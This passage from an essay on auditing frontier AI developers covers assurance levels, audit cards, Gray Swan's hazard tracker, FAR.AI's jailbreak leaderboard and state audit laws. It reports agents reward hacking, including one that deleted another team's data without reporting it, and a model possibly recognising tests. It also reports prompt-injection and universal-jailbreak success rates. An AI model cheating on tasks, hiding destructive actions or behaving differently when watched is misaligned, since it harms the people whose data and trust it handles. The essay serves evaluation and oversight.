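Higher levels also reduce what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. This can happen in several ways:

- Auditors examine the main product and miss a riskier model elsewhere. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.
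- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit, or uses different settings in practice.
- Safe parts form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but complete the same work as an agent, in a series of smaller steps.
- The company protects its public product well and its training systems badly, so a thief can take the weights and use them without any of the product's safeguards.

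The paper treats payment as an unsolved problem. In other fields, an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm that worked only for the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and charged them equally, would get 12.5% of its fees from each. At AAL-3, the money must come from someone other than the audited company, which would remove the incentive problem that researchers found among pollution auditors in India.

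Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if demand grew. This is a reason to look for other opinions on how much auditing the industry needs, though it doesn't make the scale less useful.

### Where current work falls on the scale

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and drew on much more internal evidence, so it was arguably closer to AAL-2. However, it did not cover the company's safety practices as a whole.

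AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra partly fit the description of AAL-1, because AISI had early access and could test the model without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. But they were an outside test rather than an audit, because the results describe the model's behaviour in a simulation, not how OpenAI decides on a release or runs its own tests. As a government body, AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, but it does depend on them for early access, which can be valuable. The paper credits AISI and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

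Some readers learn about an outside review only from the developer's model card, in the developer's words. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Outside experts reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could retrain the models to cause harm, and OpenAI described their recommendations in its model card. This kind of review can improve a test before anyone relies on the results. But this review covered only the method for one set of tests, so it supports a narrower conclusion than an AAL-1 audit of the whole release would.

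### What an audit card discloses

Readers can place an evaluation on this scale only if they know what access the evaluator had. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of disclosures, which an evaluator could publish separately or include in a system card. They cover six topics:

- Who did the evaluation, and what expertise and background do they have?
- What did they evaluate, and for what purpose? The answer should say what changes would make the result out of date.
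- How did they test it, and how should readers interpret the scores?
- What access, time, money and computing power did they have?
- How did somebody choose the evaluators, and who paid them?
- Did anyone independent review the work, and how can readers report an error?

Throughout the card, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can redact sensitive details.

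Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. On each topic, a report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for the choice and payment of evaluators. Seventeen disclosed nothing on that last topic. The omission matters less in a report by a developer's own staff, since readers can guess who paid them, but the outside evaluators' reports also scored zero on that topic.

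The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so an evaluator who admitted that nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, could get full marks for that topic. Practice has improved in some cases since then. For example, METR's summary of its work on Opus 5.5 covers payment and Anthropic's role in editing the text.

### Gray Swan's tracker as a test case

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results that covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, on 1 December 2026. The company writes the benchmarks, runs new models on them and says it publishes every result. It keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

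Many of the attacks it uses come from public contests, in which people compete for prizes by trying to break models whose names they can't see. In the November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Almost three-quarters of the participants never broke a model, so a small group of testers might easily miss attacks that a skilled minority can find.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, for instance by tampering with the scoring or doing something off limits. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of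 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The models rank differently on prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a buyer whose agent reads email from strangers, these figures probably matter more than the ones on cheating.

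#### Reading the percentages

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 2.9% on safeguards against biological misuse can't be compared with Gemini's 2.3%, because the benchmarks count attempts differently. Astra's score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while Gemini's is the chance of success within 15 attacks. If attempts were fully independent, which real ones aren't, a 2.9% chance per attempt would give about a 36% chance (1 − 0.971¹⁵) of at least one success in 15 attempts.

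Small differences at the top of the ranking may also be due to chance. If each of the 25 scenarios had two variants, the reward-hacking test would have 250 runs per model. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate would then mean it cheated in two runs, and cheating in two more would double the rate. But a difference of a few runs would be unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

GPT-6.2 Astra may also have recognised that some of the tests were tests, which would make its measured rate of cheating lower than its rate in ordinary work. Keeping the questions private doesn't solve this problem, because a model can recognise that a situation is artificial without having seen it before.

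#### Gray Swan's independence

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls its findings, according to iAfrica. This is better for readers than letting a developer edit the results. But the company has ties to the industry it ranks. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are in the rankings, and Meta is credited in a changelog entry for the reward-hacking benchmark. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which suggests that it did not buy a favorable result.

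Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in model security, because buyers who worry about it may pay for protection. The same changelog lists results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models, so the company appears to be ranking at least one product it helped make. This does not show that any score is wrong. A full audit card for the tracker would list the developers that pay Gray Swan for other work and any positions its founders hold with them.

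### Audits that laws require and companies promise

No developer was required to give Gray Swan or METR access, and some governments now want outside scrutiny to depend less on goodwill. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, notes that the California law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If auditors judge a developer against its own safety framework, as the SB 53 model would suggest, they can find that it broke a promise but not that the promise was too weak. For example, a company that promised to test whether every model could help with biological weapons could fail if it skipped one, while a company that promised only to "consider" such tests would be harder to fault. The audits' usefulness to customers will also depend on how much of each report becomes public, since customers learn very little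 from knowing only that an audit took place.

California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Each organisation would propose its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, so two certified models might have met different requirements, and a buyer would need to see the plan as well as the certificate to know what those requirements were.

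A related California measure, AB 1405, provides for a state register of AI auditors. The register could help customers check who an auditor is, but the measure doesn't set a safety standard for auditors to apply.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. An audit of internal controls would mainly show whether a company's own rules work in practice, much as a SOC 2 report does for security. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so it couldn't force a company to publish audit findings it disliked.

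In August, the government announced a separate framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models. It is not releasing the framework publicly, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but if a company announced that its model had done well under the framework, outsiders couldn't tell what the model had to do.

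Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators might notice things that a visitor would miss, such as staff deciding to continue a test after an alert, as happened at OpenAI in June. AAL-3 also involves seeing decisions as they happen, but for that level Brundage and colleagues would require multiple auditors, the authority to examine anything, and payment from a source other than the company. A company could keep its pledge while choosing the evaluators, limiting what they see, and letting them publish only what it approves. Unless the evaluators have criteria to apply, they can only report what they saw and what they think of it.

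### Whether audits make public cards unnecessary

If auditors can read all of a developer's confidential records, the developer might reasonably ask why it should also publish a long system card. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because some details would help attackers and should stay secret, and much of the rest requires expert interpretation. For example, readers could not have learned from Anthropic's system cards that its bioweapon filters were missing from some conversations, but an auditor might have found out.

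However, the public would then have to trust the auditor. The paper itself warns about Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in scandal after auditors approved their accounts. It also describes an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where many people believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. If developers stopped publishing cards, outsiders would have less evidence to help them notice anything an auditor had missed.

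Published results also let people check one source against another. For example, OpenAI and AISI published conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra, so customers could see that the model's good behaviour depended on the task. An auditor's one-page summary might have combined the two results and called the controls "generally adequate".

Customers also have different questions. For example, a hospital may want to know a model's scores on health advice, which it can't learn from an auditor's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low.

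Audits can also lag behind releases. An AAL-2 audit takes months, but Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. An auditor who started with Opus 5 might still have been auditing it when customers switched to Opus 5.5. The paper proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when something important changes, and that auditors should continuously monitor the fast-changing parts of a system. This would help, but until such monitoring exists, a card published on release day will usually be more current than an audit.

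#### Opinions and findings

Auditors also need criteria to audit against, and according to the paper, no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Without them, an auditor can give an opinion about a company but can't conclude that it conforms to a standard.

Two of the paper's sample conclusions illustrate the difference. At AAL-2, an auditor might confirm that the company followed its "release gate", the checks it requires before a release. This is a finding of conformity, because the checks are written down and another auditor with the same records should reach the same answer. An auditor might also agree with the company that the risk from its models is "currently low". This is an opinion, because another auditor could call the risk moderate on the same evidence without making a mistake. The opinion may still be very valuable if the auditor is an expert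 who saw evidence that others can't, but its value depends on the auditor's judgement.

Some testers have started to write their own criteria. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a ranking of safeguards and a "Minimal Standard", a list of attacks that a frontier model should withstand. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, all built from publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none for Fable 5.

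FAR.AI wrote both the standard and the test, so a model that fails has failed FAR.AI's requirements rather than the industry's. But developers can read and dispute those requirements, which they can't do with an auditor's general impression that safeguards are weak. FAR.AI also describes its standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be vulnerable to unpublished attacks.

An auditor could already check a system card against clear criteria, using the developer's own statements. The auditor could rerun a sample of the tests, check that the developer ran the others as described, and search the records for unfavourable results that the card omits. None of this would have to wait for a committee to agree on how safe a frontier model should be. Customers would still have to decide whether the results were good enough for their purposes, but they would have better reason to believe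 them.
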